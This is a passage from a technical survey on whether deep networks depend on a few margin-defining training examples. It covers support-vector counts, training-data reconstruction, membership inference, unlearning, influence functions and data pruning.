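The idea that a few examples determine the classifier comes from data with many more points than dimensions. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) quotes formulas by Buhot and Gordon for the fraction of points that are support vectors in linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs. The fraction is about 9.5% when there are ten times as many points as dimensions, and about 99.8% when there are ten times as many dimensions as points.

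*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with high probability, every training point is a support vector when there are enough dimensions. The hard-margin solution then gives every point a margin of exactly 1, so it is also the smallest weight vector that fits the labels exactly. Gradient descent from the origin therefore reaches the same classifier with the squared loss as with the logistic loss.

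Hsu and colleagues found a test for whether every training point is a support vector. The test leaves out one point at a time and computes the smallest weights that give all the others a margin of exactly 1. Every training point is a support vector if and only if those weights give the left-out point a margin below 1 each time.

The test also shows how many dimensions are necessary. Suppose there are n points in d dimensions, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and labels unrelated to the inputs. When d is much larger than n, the weights fitted to the other points have a length of about √(n/d), so the left-out point's margin has mean zero and a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such margins is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero, or √(2n log n / d), which is below 1 if d is greater than about 2n log n.

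Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that a sharp transition occurs at this value for Gaussian inputs, and saw the same transition in simulations with many other distributions. The transition occurs at about 14,000 dimensions for a thousand points and about 1.1 million dimensions for 50,000 points.

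For less regular data, the relevant measure is an effective dimension, such as the total variance divided by the largest variance of any single feature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a linear classifier on the pixels of all 50,000 training images is far below the threshold. The gradients of a deep network have millions of coordinates, but these are strongly dependent, so the theorems do not determine which side of the threshold a network falls on. The norm also matters. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that the transition needs a much higher dimension for the L1 margin, which two-layer diagonal networks favour.

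Hsu and colleagues point out that every training point can be a support vector even without noisy labels. Muthukumar and colleagues identify settings in which this happens and the classifier still predicts well on new data. The leave-one-out bound is useless in these settings because it allows an error of 100%.

When all points are support vectors, each can have very little influence on the weights. If n inputs have equal lengths and are orthogonal, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Deleting one of a thousand such points turns the separator by only 1.8 degrees. But the deleted point's own margin falls from 1 to 0, which is the largest effect it could have on its own prediction without flipping the class.

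The same thing can happen in nonlinear networks. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) studies two-layer leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data. At every KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem, all the multipliers are strictly positive, so every training point lies exactly on the margin. Gradient flow converges to such a solution from any starting weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) shows that the network has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier if the data are close enough to orthogonal. That classifier's weights are a nearly uniform average of the labelled inputs, so no small subset of examples determines the boundary.

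### Early counts in trained networks

In 2018, *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* reported the number of support vectors for small ReLU networks trained to distinguish the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9. The method writes a network's output as a weighted sum of features, one for each path from an input pixel through one neuron per layer. A path's feature is the pixel value if all its neurons are active and zero otherwise, and its weight is the product of the network weights along it. After training, the researchers froze these features, fitted a support vector machine to them and counted its support vectors.

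The standard network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and 20,000 training images. The main results were:

- About 15% of the training images were support vectors, and the share fell towards 10% as the training set grew.
- With random labels, the share rose to about 60%. The paper explains this as the usual 10% plus the half of the images whose random labels contradict the pattern the network has learned.
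- The share grew roughly with the logarithm of the width and fell with depth. Going from three layers to six more than halved it.

These are support vectors of a machine fitted afterwards, and the paper assumes without proof that the network solves the same problem. The margin also differs from the one in the KKT theorems because it uses the L2 norm of the path products instead of the norm of the weights. On a two-layer diagonal network, maximising the path-based margin gives the L2 separator, whereas gradient descent favours the L1 separator.

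The main evidence for the assumption comes from convolutional networks that separate frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The fitted machine and the network agreed on at least 99% of validation images and mostly made the same mistakes. However, two classifiers can agree this closely and still have different support vectors.

The counts may also include points inside the margin. The fitting software used a soft-margin machine with a penalty constant of 0.00001, and the soft-margin solution equals the hard-margin one only if the constant is at least as large as the largest hard-margin multiplier. The paper argues that the constant makes no difference on separable data, but that is true only when this condition holds. The experimenters write that varying the constant did not change their results, which suggests that the problem was small, but they do not show those runs.

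In *Deep Support Vectors*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) claimed to find support vectors in standard image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their "DeepKKT" conditions require that the network classify each chosen image correctly, that the network's weights equal the sum of the images' negative loss gradients, each scaled by a multiplier, and that no multiplier be negative. Another condition keeps generated images looking natural. The conditions omit complementary slackness, which gives points beyond the margin a multiplier of zero, but Lee and colleagues argue from experiments that their images satisfy it implicitly.

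Using loss gradients in place of margin gradients makes the multipliers hard to interpret. A point's loss gradient already contains the factor −ℓ′(qₙ), which shrinks as its margin grows. At a stationary point with weight decay, the weights equal the sum of the negative loss gradients divided by λ, so giving every training point the same multiplier, 1/λ, satisfies the equation. Equal multipliers also work late in training without weight decay, once the weights point in the same direction as the negative gradient of the total loss. If the gradients are linearly independent, no other solution exists, so the exact multipliers cannot rank the training points.

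Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the equivalence with ordinary support vectors only intuitively. They found that images with large fitted multipliers were more useful for training than random ones. A new network trained on the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 images per class reached about 34% test accuracy, against 30% for ten random images per class. This supports using the multipliers to choose examples, but it is far from recovering the original classifier, whereas training on x₁ and x₂ alone does recover it in the linear example.

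## Do trained weights single out the points near the margin?

If a network's weights are a weighted sum of gradients at the points on its margin, it may be possible to recover those points from the weights. Researchers have tried this by solving for the training images and by fitting a coefficient to each image in a known pool. They have also studied the effect of subtracting a single point's term from the weights.

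### Solving for the training images

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) treats the stationarity condition as a system of equations with known weights and unknown training images. Each weight gives one equation. The paper's main network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons, has about 4 million weights. A training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images has about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns.

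The method starts from random images, half assigned to each class, and random multipliers. It uses at least twice as many images as the training set contains. Gradient descent then adjusts the images and multipliers to reduce the squared distance between the network's weights and the weighted sum. Penalties discourage negative multipliers and pixel values outside the normal range. The method does not use the condition that support vectors have a margin of exactly 1, because the trained weights approach a KKT point only in direction and the attacker does not know the scale.

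The networks stayed close to the conditions of the KKT theorem. They had biases only in the first layer, started with very small first-layer weights, and were trained for a million epochs on the full training set without weight decay. On a toy problem with 20 points on a circle, the method recovered all 20. It also recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly noisy images from networks trained on 500 images, either animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 or odd and even digits from MNIST. By comparison, at most three or four of the first layer's 1,000 weight vectors looked like a training image.

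Haim and colleagues picked these images out by matching each real training image with the candidates closest to it. They had 100,000 candidates for each network trained on 500 images, from 100 runs of the method with different settings. The weights clearly hold enough information to produce the images, but an attacker without the training set would also have to tell real images from noise.

### Are the recovered images on the margin?

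Haim and colleagues scored reconstructions by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and counted scores above 0.4 as good. When they plotted each training image's best score against the network's output for that image, the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. The method also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer and on one trained with random batches. Reconstructions from networks trained for 10,000 epochs instead of a million were about as good, even from an MNIST network that still misclassified some of its training images.

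Despite this pattern, the weights may still contain information about points beyond the margin. This method could hardly find a point with a multiplier near zero, because such a point adds almost nothing to the sum. Haim and colleagues leave open whether a better method could.

The small starting weights also make the results harder to interpret. With a standard initialisation, the reconstructions were worse even for networks trained on 10 or 50 images. Haim and colleagues conjecture that small starting weights speed up convergence to a KKT point, but they also have a simpler effect. In a fully connected network, every gradient step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of training images. If those weights start near zero, they stay close to such a sum throughout training, whether or not the network is near a KKT point. The stationarity condition is stricter, because it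 ties the coefficients of all the neurons to a single multiplier per image.

In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, much of the same team extended the method to ten classes. With 500 CIFAR-10 training images, a ten-class network yielded 101 good reconstructions and a two-class network yielded 40. The team attributes the difference to networks with more classes having more images on their margins.

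They also found that weight decay made reconstruction possible from networks with standard starting weights and from a small convolutional network, where the original method had failed. For some strengths of weight decay, more training images lay on the margin and more could be recovered. But weight decay leads to the same kind of sum without any margin maximisation, and two of the team's results can only be explained this way. Reconstruction worked on networks that still made training errors, to which the KKT theorem does not apply, and on networks trained with the squared loss, for which the margin has no special meaning. In the squared-loss networks, the images with the highest loss were the easiest to recover, which fits the weight-decay formula because each point's coefficient is proportional to the slope of its loss.

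Being on the margin does not make an image recoverable, either. The largest experiment used a network with 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer and 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a data set with 100 classes. Most of the training images were on or close to the margin, but only a few dozen had good reconstructions. The large share of images near the margin is also evidence against the idea that only a few examples lie there, at least for a wide network with many classes and only 50 images per class.

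The number of recoverable images depends strongly on the network's size relative to the data. All of the images could be recovered from a sufficiently wide network trained on ten, but at most 8% could be recovered from even the widest networks trained on 500 images in two classes. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also reports that reconstruction from 100 data points improves with width. Most of this work uses small networks without skip connections or data augmentation, although *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the method to classifiers trained by transfer learning.

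### Different data sets can explain the same weights

A system with more equations than unknowns can still have more than one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many other sets of points can satisfy the same stationarity equations as the training set.

Their argument relies on the gradient of a two-layer ReLU network at a point being linear in that point as long as the same neurons stay active. One can therefore replace a training point with two others on opposite sides of it, and split its multiplier between them so that their weighted average is the original point, without changing the weighted sum of gradients. One can also merge two points with the same label and the same active neurons into one point between them.

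In the two-neuron ReLU network, very different training points can give the same weights. At the network's suboptimal limit, the one remaining neuron points straight up, and the training points p = (1, 0.25) and q = (−1, 0.25) each have a multiplier of 2. The points (100, 0.25) and (−100, 0.25) with the same multipliers give exactly the same weights, and so does the single point (0, 0.25) with a multiplier of 4. All of these points have a margin of 1. The weights determine the height of the training points but contain no information about their horizontal positions or how many there were.

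Refael and colleagues show that, for two-layer networks at a KKT point, the alternative points can be arbitrarily far from the real ones whenever the training points do not span the input space. Any set of 500 CIFAR-10 images meets this condition, because each image has 3,072 dimensions. The theorem does not apply directly to the three-layer networks of Haim and colleagues, but it suggests that their success depended partly on the limits on pixel values and on where the search started. When Refael and colleagues gave the attack less information about the range of the data, it converged to points farther from the training set, on both synthetic data and CIFAR images.

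The two groups disagree about whether longer training makes reconstruction easier. Haim and colleagues report better reconstructions after more epochs, while Refael and colleagues find that networks closer to a KKT point are harder to attack. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) describes the theory behind the reconstruction method as still incomplete.

The optimizer matters too. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) predicted that weights trained with Adam would reveal much less, because the stationarity condition for Adam's L∞ norm depends only on the positions and signs of the largest weights. They adapted the attack to each optimizer's norm and tested it on networks trained on 500 MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Reconstructions were recognisable for stochastic gradient descent and Muon, but largely unrecognisable for Adam. Muon's were usually better than stochastic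 gradient descent's, although this depended on the architecture and the length of training. The results agree with the theory of optimizer-dependent margins, but a failed reconstruction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may be harder for Adam.

### Finding the training images in a larger pool

Golbari and colleagues' method, ImpMIA, uses real images instead of inventing them. It starts from a pool that contains the training set and images the network has never seen. It computes the margin gradient of every image and fits one coefficient per image so that the weighted sum of the gradients points in the same direction as the network's weights. If the weights are a sum over training gradients, the training images should get the large coefficients.

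Golbari and colleagues applied this to ResNet-18 networks, each trained on 25,000 images for 400 epochs with weight decay and data augmentation. In the main test, the pool held 80,000 images, 50,000 of them from other data sets. They discarded images that the network misclassified, fitted the coefficients separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights, and combined the results into one score per image.

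Their strictest measure is the true-positive rate at zero false positives, which is the share of training images that score higher than every unseen image. They compared their method with LiRA, which trains 256 other networks on parts of the pool and uses them to test whether the target network's loss on an image is typical of training images. RMIA is a related method. A simpler baseline ranks images by the size of their margin gradient. CINIC-10 is a larger data set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

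| Method | Attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted coefficients (ImpMIA) | weights and pool only | 1.41% | 5.26% | 2.47% |
| LiRA | pool only | 0.17% | 2.36% | 0.66% |
| RMIA | pool only | 0.01% | 1.22% | 0.03% |
| Size of margin gradient | weights and pool only | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Fitted coefficients (ImpMIA) | full | 0.90% | 6.73% | 2.28% |
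| LiRA | full | 3.56% | 15.25% | 5.03% |

In the "full" setting, the attacker also knows how the target network was trained, all the images come from the same data set, and half of them are training images. LiRA can then imitate the target closely and finds two to four times as many training images as ImpMIA. In the other setting, LiRA's 256 networks use the wrong learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs, so the comparison is more a test of how much LiRA depends on knowing how the target was trained than a test of support vectors.

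Chance is a better baseline than LiRA for judging what the weights contain. A rate of 1.41% means that about 350 of the 25,000 training images score above every unseen image, whereas a random ranking would put fewer than one there on average. The signal remains when the unseen images come from the same data set, so it does not depend on recognising images from a different one. It is also much stronger than the signal from gradient size alone. Still, more than 98% of the CIFAR-10 training images score below at least one unseen image.

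### Which images get the large coefficients?

Golbari and colleagues plotted each image's score against its distance from the decision boundary, measured as the correct class's output minus the highest other output. The images closest to the boundary were mostly ones the network had not trained on. Nearly all the training images with high scores were slightly farther out. We would expect this if training pushes the training images back to a margin, while unseen images can fall inside it. On this explanation, the large coefficients belong to training images near the margin rather than to the images closest to the boundary.

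However, the method helps produce this pattern. The fit includes a penalty that reduces the coefficients of images with large margins, and later adjustments raise the scores of images with small margins. A further adjustment lowers an image's score if its margin is far from that of the top-scoring images in its class. The method found 1.41% of the CIFAR-10 training images with the later adjustments and 1.23% without them. The fitted coefficients can therefore identify training images without those adjustments, but this result doesn't show that the coefficients would fall with distance if the fit had no margin penalty.

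There are also reasons to doubt that margin maximisation explains the result. ResNet-18 is not homogeneous, so the KKT theorem does not cover it. Weight decay can produce the same sum, but only where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, and no such point exists with batch normalisation. Scaling the weights of a normalised layer leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to those weights. It cannot cancel the gradient of the weight-decay term, which is parallel to them. The weight-decay formula is therefore at best an approximation for this network.

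The method also works without weight decay. For networks trained without it, the rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.62%, which is not clearly different from 1.41% given a standard error of about 0.3 points. One possible explanation is that training without weight decay adds only gradients from training images to the starting weights. If the gradients at the end of training resemble those from earlier steps, training images will tend to get larger coefficients than unseen ones, whether or not the network has reached a KKT point.

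The experiment is therefore good evidence that the weights of a realistic image classifier are partly a sum over its training gradients, but much weaker evidence that this sum is the one given by the margin problem. To show that, the coefficients would have to be close to zero for all training images beyond the margin when measured without a penalty that pushes them toward zero.

### Subtracting one point's term

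If the weights are a sum with one term per training point, subtracting a term should remove that point's contribution. Melamed and colleagues analyse this for unlearning a point r, using a single step of gradient ascent on that point's loss. The gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of yᵣ∇f(xᵣ; w), so the step subtracts a multiple of the same vector that appears in point r's term. If qᵣ is the point's margin and αᵣ its multiplier, a step of size αᵣ/|ℓ′(qᵣ)| cancels the term.

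What remains is a weighted sum over the other points, but it may not solve their margin problem. Take the linear example with x₁ = (0.5, 1.5), x₂ = (1.5, 0.5) and x₃ = (3, 3), and subtract the term for x₁. Then add a near-duplicate of x₁ at (0.6, 1.6), which has a margin of 1.1 and a multiplier of zero, and do the same again. The table gives the angle between w and the first axis:

| Training points | Before | After subtracting the term for x₁ | After retraining without x₁ |
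|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 45° | 18° | 18° |
| The same plus (0.6, 1.6) | 45° | 18° | 39° |

In the first case, the subtraction gives exactly the retrained separator. In the second, retraining makes the near-duplicate a support vector in place of x₁, which the subtraction cannot do. The separator after subtraction is 21 degrees from the retrained one, while the original separator is only 6 degrees from it.

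Melamed and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the training points are nearly orthogonal. Each point's squared length must be between 0.9 and 1.1. With m training points, the inner product of any two must be at most κ/(4m) in absolute value, where κ is below 0.1. Suppose a linear classifier starts as an (ε, δ)-approximate KKT point, where ε bounds the error in stationarity and δ the error in complementary slackness. After a step of the right size, they prove two things:

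- The new weights point in the direction of an approximate KKT point for the remaining data. The error in stationarity is at most ε + εκ/(m − κ), so it barely grows. The error in complementary slackness grows by at most δκ/(m − κ) + 7.2κ/m.
- The cosine similarity between the new weights and the maximum-margin separator of the remaining points is at least 1 − C(√κ + √ε + √δ), where C is a constant.

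The first guarantee shows that the step reduces the error in stationarity. Without the step, the forgotten point's term would still be in the weights, and since that term has a length of about 1, the error would also be about 1.

The ReLU theorem covers two-layer networks with n hidden neurons and fixed output weights. The subtraction can switch neurons on or off for the remaining points, which also changes the gradients at those points. The proof therefore constructs slightly different weights that keep the same neurons active on each of those points. This requires a much stricter limit on the inner products, κ/(4mn), with κ at most 0.01. The new weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − 82κ/m with an approximate KKT point for the remaining data. That point's stationarity error is at most slightly more than ε + 23κ/√m.

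The cosine bound alone can be weak. With a thousand points and κ = 0.01, it allows an angle of 2.3 degrees. Deleting one of a thousand orthogonal points turns a linear separator by only 1.8 degrees, so a linear classifier left unchanged would already satisfy the bound. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee when κ is smaller.

The only experiment used two-layer networks with 400 hidden neurons, trained with slight weight decay on ten random points in 1,000 dimensions. Steps of about the predicted size gave the smallest error in stationarity for the remaining nine points. Two such random points typically have an inner product of about 0.03, about 50,000 times the theorem's limit, so the prediction about step size held well outside the proven range. The experiment did not test whether the network matched one retrained on only those nine points.

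When data are nearly orthogonal, every training point also tends to be a support vector. Melamed and colleagues use this to prove that unlearning does not harm accuracy on data from two Gaussian clusters. Each training point shifts the classifier's output on new points from the same cluster towards the correct label, so the classifier still works after unlearning any one training point.

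## Are the most influential examples the ones near the boundary?

Subtracting a point's term from the weights matches retraining only if no other training point can take its place. Changing the training data and seeing how the trained network changes is a more direct way to find which examples it depends on. This measures leave-one-out influence rather than the size of a multiplier. If the support-vector picture holds for deep networks, a small group of examples near the boundary should have nearly all the influence, and deleting the rest should barely change the classifier.

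### Ways of measuring influence

Deleting one example and retraining once reveals little about its influence, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starts already differ. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, say that getting reliable estimates this way for every example in a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. They instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. To estimate one image's influence, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not, so they could reuse the same 4,000 networks for every image.

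In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small ResNets on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's margin on that image from which training images the network was trained on. The formula has one coefficient per training image, and an L1 penalty sets many of them to zero. On new random halves, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over many networks.

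Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this tool from statistics to neural networks. If w minimises the total loss, deleting training point n changes the minimiser by approximately

H⁻¹∇ℓₙ,

where ∇ℓₙ is the gradient of that point's loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. For logistic regression on MNIST, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Koh and Liang also found a good match for a convolutional network, but there they retrained from the finished weights. That test could not detect an example that had mattered only early in training.

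In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute influence as an exact derivative by applying the chain rule backwards through every training step. They fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so the estimate is for one network instead of an average over random starts. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For instruction-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97.

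The estimates become less accurate as more data are removed, because they are linear and the true effect is not. Computing them for each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training often doesn't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the estimates then miss any influence the data had during those steps, which is when the distant point r turned the neurons in the earlier two-neuron example. Ilyas and Engstrom tested how well their estimates predict the results of retraining, not whether the influential images lie near the boundary.

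### Why influence functions struggle on separable data

In logistic regression, the influence formula contains the factor 1/(1 + e^q), where q is the training point's margin. A low margin therefore raises a point's influence, and Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate the weights as a result. However, the formula assumes a minimum that separable data do not have, so it does not directly support the support-vector picture. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes the usual remedy, adding a penalty on the weights. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) notes that without a penalty, the Hessian of logistic regression almost surely shrinks exponentially as the norm of the weights grows along a fixed direction.

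The formula then divides one vanishing quantity by another. Take the three-point example with x₁ = (0.5, 1.5), x₂ = (1.5, 0.5) and x₃ = (3, 3), under gradient flow from the origin with the exponential loss. Late in training, the gradient of x₁ and the relevant entries of the Hessian all shrink like 1/t. The predicted effect of deleting x₁ therefore settles at a fixed change in the weights, (0.25, −0.75). But the weights keep growing, so this fixed change turns them less and less:

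| Time t | Predicted turn after deleting x₁ | Actual turn after retraining for the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7° | 24° |
| 1,000,000 | 4° | 25° |
| 10¹² | 2° | 26° |

In the limit the prediction is zero, while the true turn is 27 degrees.

The formula has another problem when there are more weights than training points, the setting that most resembles a deep network. If the points are linearly independent and the loss is exponential, it predicts that deleting any point lowers that point's own margin by exactly 1 and leaves the other margins unchanged. A point far beyond the margin has a small gradient, but the formula divides it by an equally small curvature, so it cannot distinguish that point from a support vector.

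Practitioners usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Once the gradients are tiny compared with that constant, the influence estimates for all points approach zero. This could explain why Yeh and colleagues found influence values of zero for every training point on some test images. Weight decay gives the loss a proper minimum, but *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* argues that it is an inadequate basis for the theory. The error terms in earlier analyses grow like 1/λ³ as the penalty λ shrinks, but influence functions did better in experiments with a small λ than those terms suggest.

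Influence estimates have a poor record in deep networks partly because they are calculated crudely. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed the product with H⁻¹ more accurately, and the correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining reached about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over several networks often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the combined improvements raised it from 0.25 to 0.6. They also found that the directions of low curvature, which damping distorts most, were essential for good estimates. Claims about which examples are influential therefore deserve some caution when they rest on the older approximations.

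### Is influence concentrated on a few examples?

A single prediction often depends on a small fraction of the training images. Ilyas and colleagues took 300 random CIFAR-10 test images and used their linear formulas to find training images whose removal would make the network misclassify each one. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. They checked these sets by retraining networks without them, and for more than 90% of the test images, the retrained networks got the image wrong on average. The check matters because the L1 penalty favours sparse formulas, so a small number of non-zero coefficients would be weak evidence by itself.

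However, the sets differ from one test image to the next. A linear classifier has one set of support vectors, which determines all its predictions. Each CIFAR-10 prediction can depend on a few hundred training images even if the predictions together depend on most of the training set. The images with the largest coefficients usually look like the test image. This pattern is compatible with the margin theory, but it should appear in any network whose weights are roughly a sum of training gradients.

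For linear classifiers, the leave-one-out argument shows that the share of training points that are support vectors must be at least the leave-one-out error. This gives a rough idea of how many support vectors a deep network would need. Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 networks, trained on 70% of CIFAR-100, had a test accuracy of 72.3%. They should also get about 28% of left-out training images wrong, because those images are much like test images. If the linear argument applied, at least about 28% of the training images would be support vectors. For an MNIST network with an error of 0.8%, the minimum would be only 0.8%. The argument is not a theorem for deep networks, but it suggests that support vectors can be rare only where test error is low.

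Feldman and Zhang's direct estimates are in the same range. They define an example's memorisation score as how much including it in the training set raises the probability that the network labels it correctly. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it has trained on it. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored at least 0.25. In ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points, so the memorised images matter more than average, but random ones still matter a good deal.

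Large effects on other images are rarer. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on just one training image. Removing all the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and those test images accounted for nearly all of the drop.

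They explain this by arguing that natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes. If the training set has only one example of a subtype, the network must memorise it to do well on similar test images. Such local effects are consistent with the KKT conditions, since a support vector may have a gradient unlike that of most inputs, but they do not follow from those conditions. In a linear classifier, by contrast, deleting a support vector usually rotates the whole boundary. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 0.4, were mostly near-duplicates or photos from the same series, so some of the concentration of influence comes from how people collected the data.

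Credit for a prediction can also be divided over the whole course of training, which spreads it across many more examples. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExPLAIND* that the output of a network trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, is exactly the sum of the output at the start, a contribution from each training example at each step, and an effect of weight decay. With fine enough numerical integration, this sum reproduced every classification of the three small networks they tested. An example with a large final margin keeps the contributions it made earlier in training, whereas it contributes nothing to the KKT sum. These contributions do not show how deleting an example would change the prediction, because other examples might have made up for its absence.

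### Deleting the easy examples

Much of the case for "support vectors" in deep networks rests on experiments that remove easy examples. In 2018, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* counted how often a network classified a training example correctly and then got it wrong at a later check. The researchers called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never again got it wrong. They then removed the least forgotten examples and retrained from scratch:

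| Data set | Never forgotten in any of five runs | Removable with little or no loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 30% |

When they removed random CIFAR-10 images instead, accuracy fell quickly. They took this as support for their analogy between forgettable examples and support vectors.

The analogy with support vectors has two weaknesses. Removing the points beyond the margin leaves a maximum-margin linear separator unchanged, but the experiment shows only that networks trained with and without the easiest images have similar accuracy. The two networks may still classify many images differently. The supposed support vectors are also numerous. Only about 31% of the CIFAR-10 images were consistently unforgettable, which leaves 69% as support vectors, and once the easiest 30% were removed, the network needed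 nearly all the rest.

The link to the boundary is also indirect. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.74 between an example's number of forgetting events and its margin, but it measures the margin when the network misclassifies the example. The frequently forgotten examples were therefore far on the wrong side of the boundary at those moments, but they may not be on the margin when training ends.

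A score computed early in training comes closer to testing the margin. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) subtract the correct label, written as a vector with a single 1, from the network's predicted probabilities, take the length of the result, and average it over ten networks. With two classes and one network, the score is √2/(1 + e^q), where q is the margin, so ranking examples from highest to lowest score also ranks them from smallest to largest margin.

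Paul and colleagues used scores from the first 20 epochs to remove the easiest half of CIFAR-10, which slightly improved test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they could remove about a quarter with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier version of the paper also reported success with a gradient-based score computed before any training. Kirsch traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues withdrew it, but the results for scores from a few epochs into training still stand.

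These rankings carry over between architectures. Forgetting counts from a ResNet-18 could also be used to find 30% of CIFAR-10 that a much wider network didn't need, and Paul and colleagues reused their scores across architectures too. Margin theory gives no particular reason to expect this, because the architecture and the optimizer change the norm and hence the support vectors. Redundancy in the data is a simpler explanation. If a training set contains hundreds of similar images of aeroplanes against clear skies, any network can learn the type from a fraction of them.

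Results from scores that ignore the labels support this explanation. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) clustered ImageNet images using features learned without labels and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Removing the 20% of images closest to the centres hardly changed accuracy. As long as at least about 70–80% of the images were kept, this score worked at least as well as the best score that used labels. A score computed without labels cannot measure an image's margin, so it is possible to choose which images to keep without knowing how close they are to the decision boundary.

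More recently, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scored a set of training examples by how much uncertainty about a prediction would increase if that set were removed. Their approximation of this score depends on the inputs and the trained network's gradients, but not directly on the training labels. The method was competitive with existing ones at finding examples whose removal changes a prediction and at choosing subsets for retraining. Tailor and colleagues also point out that adding up scores for individual examples counts near-duplicates several times, even though one could replace another.

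### When easy examples are worth more

Keeping the examples near the boundary can also increase test error. Sorscher and colleagues analysed a linear "teacher" that labels random Gaussian inputs and a "student" that learns from a selected subset. When there were many inputs per dimension to choose from, keeping those nearest the teacher's boundary gave a lower test error than keeping a random subset of the same size. When there were few, it gave a higher error, and keeping the inputs farthest from the boundary worked best.

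The weighted-sum form of the maximum-margin solution helps explain this. An input near the teacher's boundary is nearly at right angles to the teacher's weights, so a sum of a few such inputs points mostly in irrelevant directions. Suppose there are 100 training points in 1,000 dimensions. Nearly every point is then a support vector, and the approximate test error of the maximum-margin separator depends on the selection as follows:

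| Selected points | Test error |
|---|---|
| All at distance 0.1 from the teacher's boundary | 49% |
| Random | 42% |
| All at distance 2 from the teacher's boundary | 31% |

All three students maximise the margin on their own training sets, but the first does barely better than chance. With many more points than dimensions, irrelevant directions cancel out, and points near the teacher's boundary locate it most precisely. Then only a small share of the points are support vectors, and the rest are safe to remove. The margin theory can therefore account for both regimes, but only without the assumption that points near the true boundary are always the most useful.

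Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 chosen with Paul and colleagues' score. Earlier researchers had missed it, probably because they started from large data sets. Paul and colleagues did see accuracy drop sharply when they kept only a small share of the highest-scoring images. They suggest that such a subset leaves out whole groups of ordinary images that appear in the test set.

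The ranking must also be accurate. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, the student ranks points using a "probe" classifier trained briefly on the full data. If the probe's weights are 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large data set cannot reduce the error any further. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A network early in training only roughly approximates the true boundary, so points near the probe's boundary may be far from the true one.

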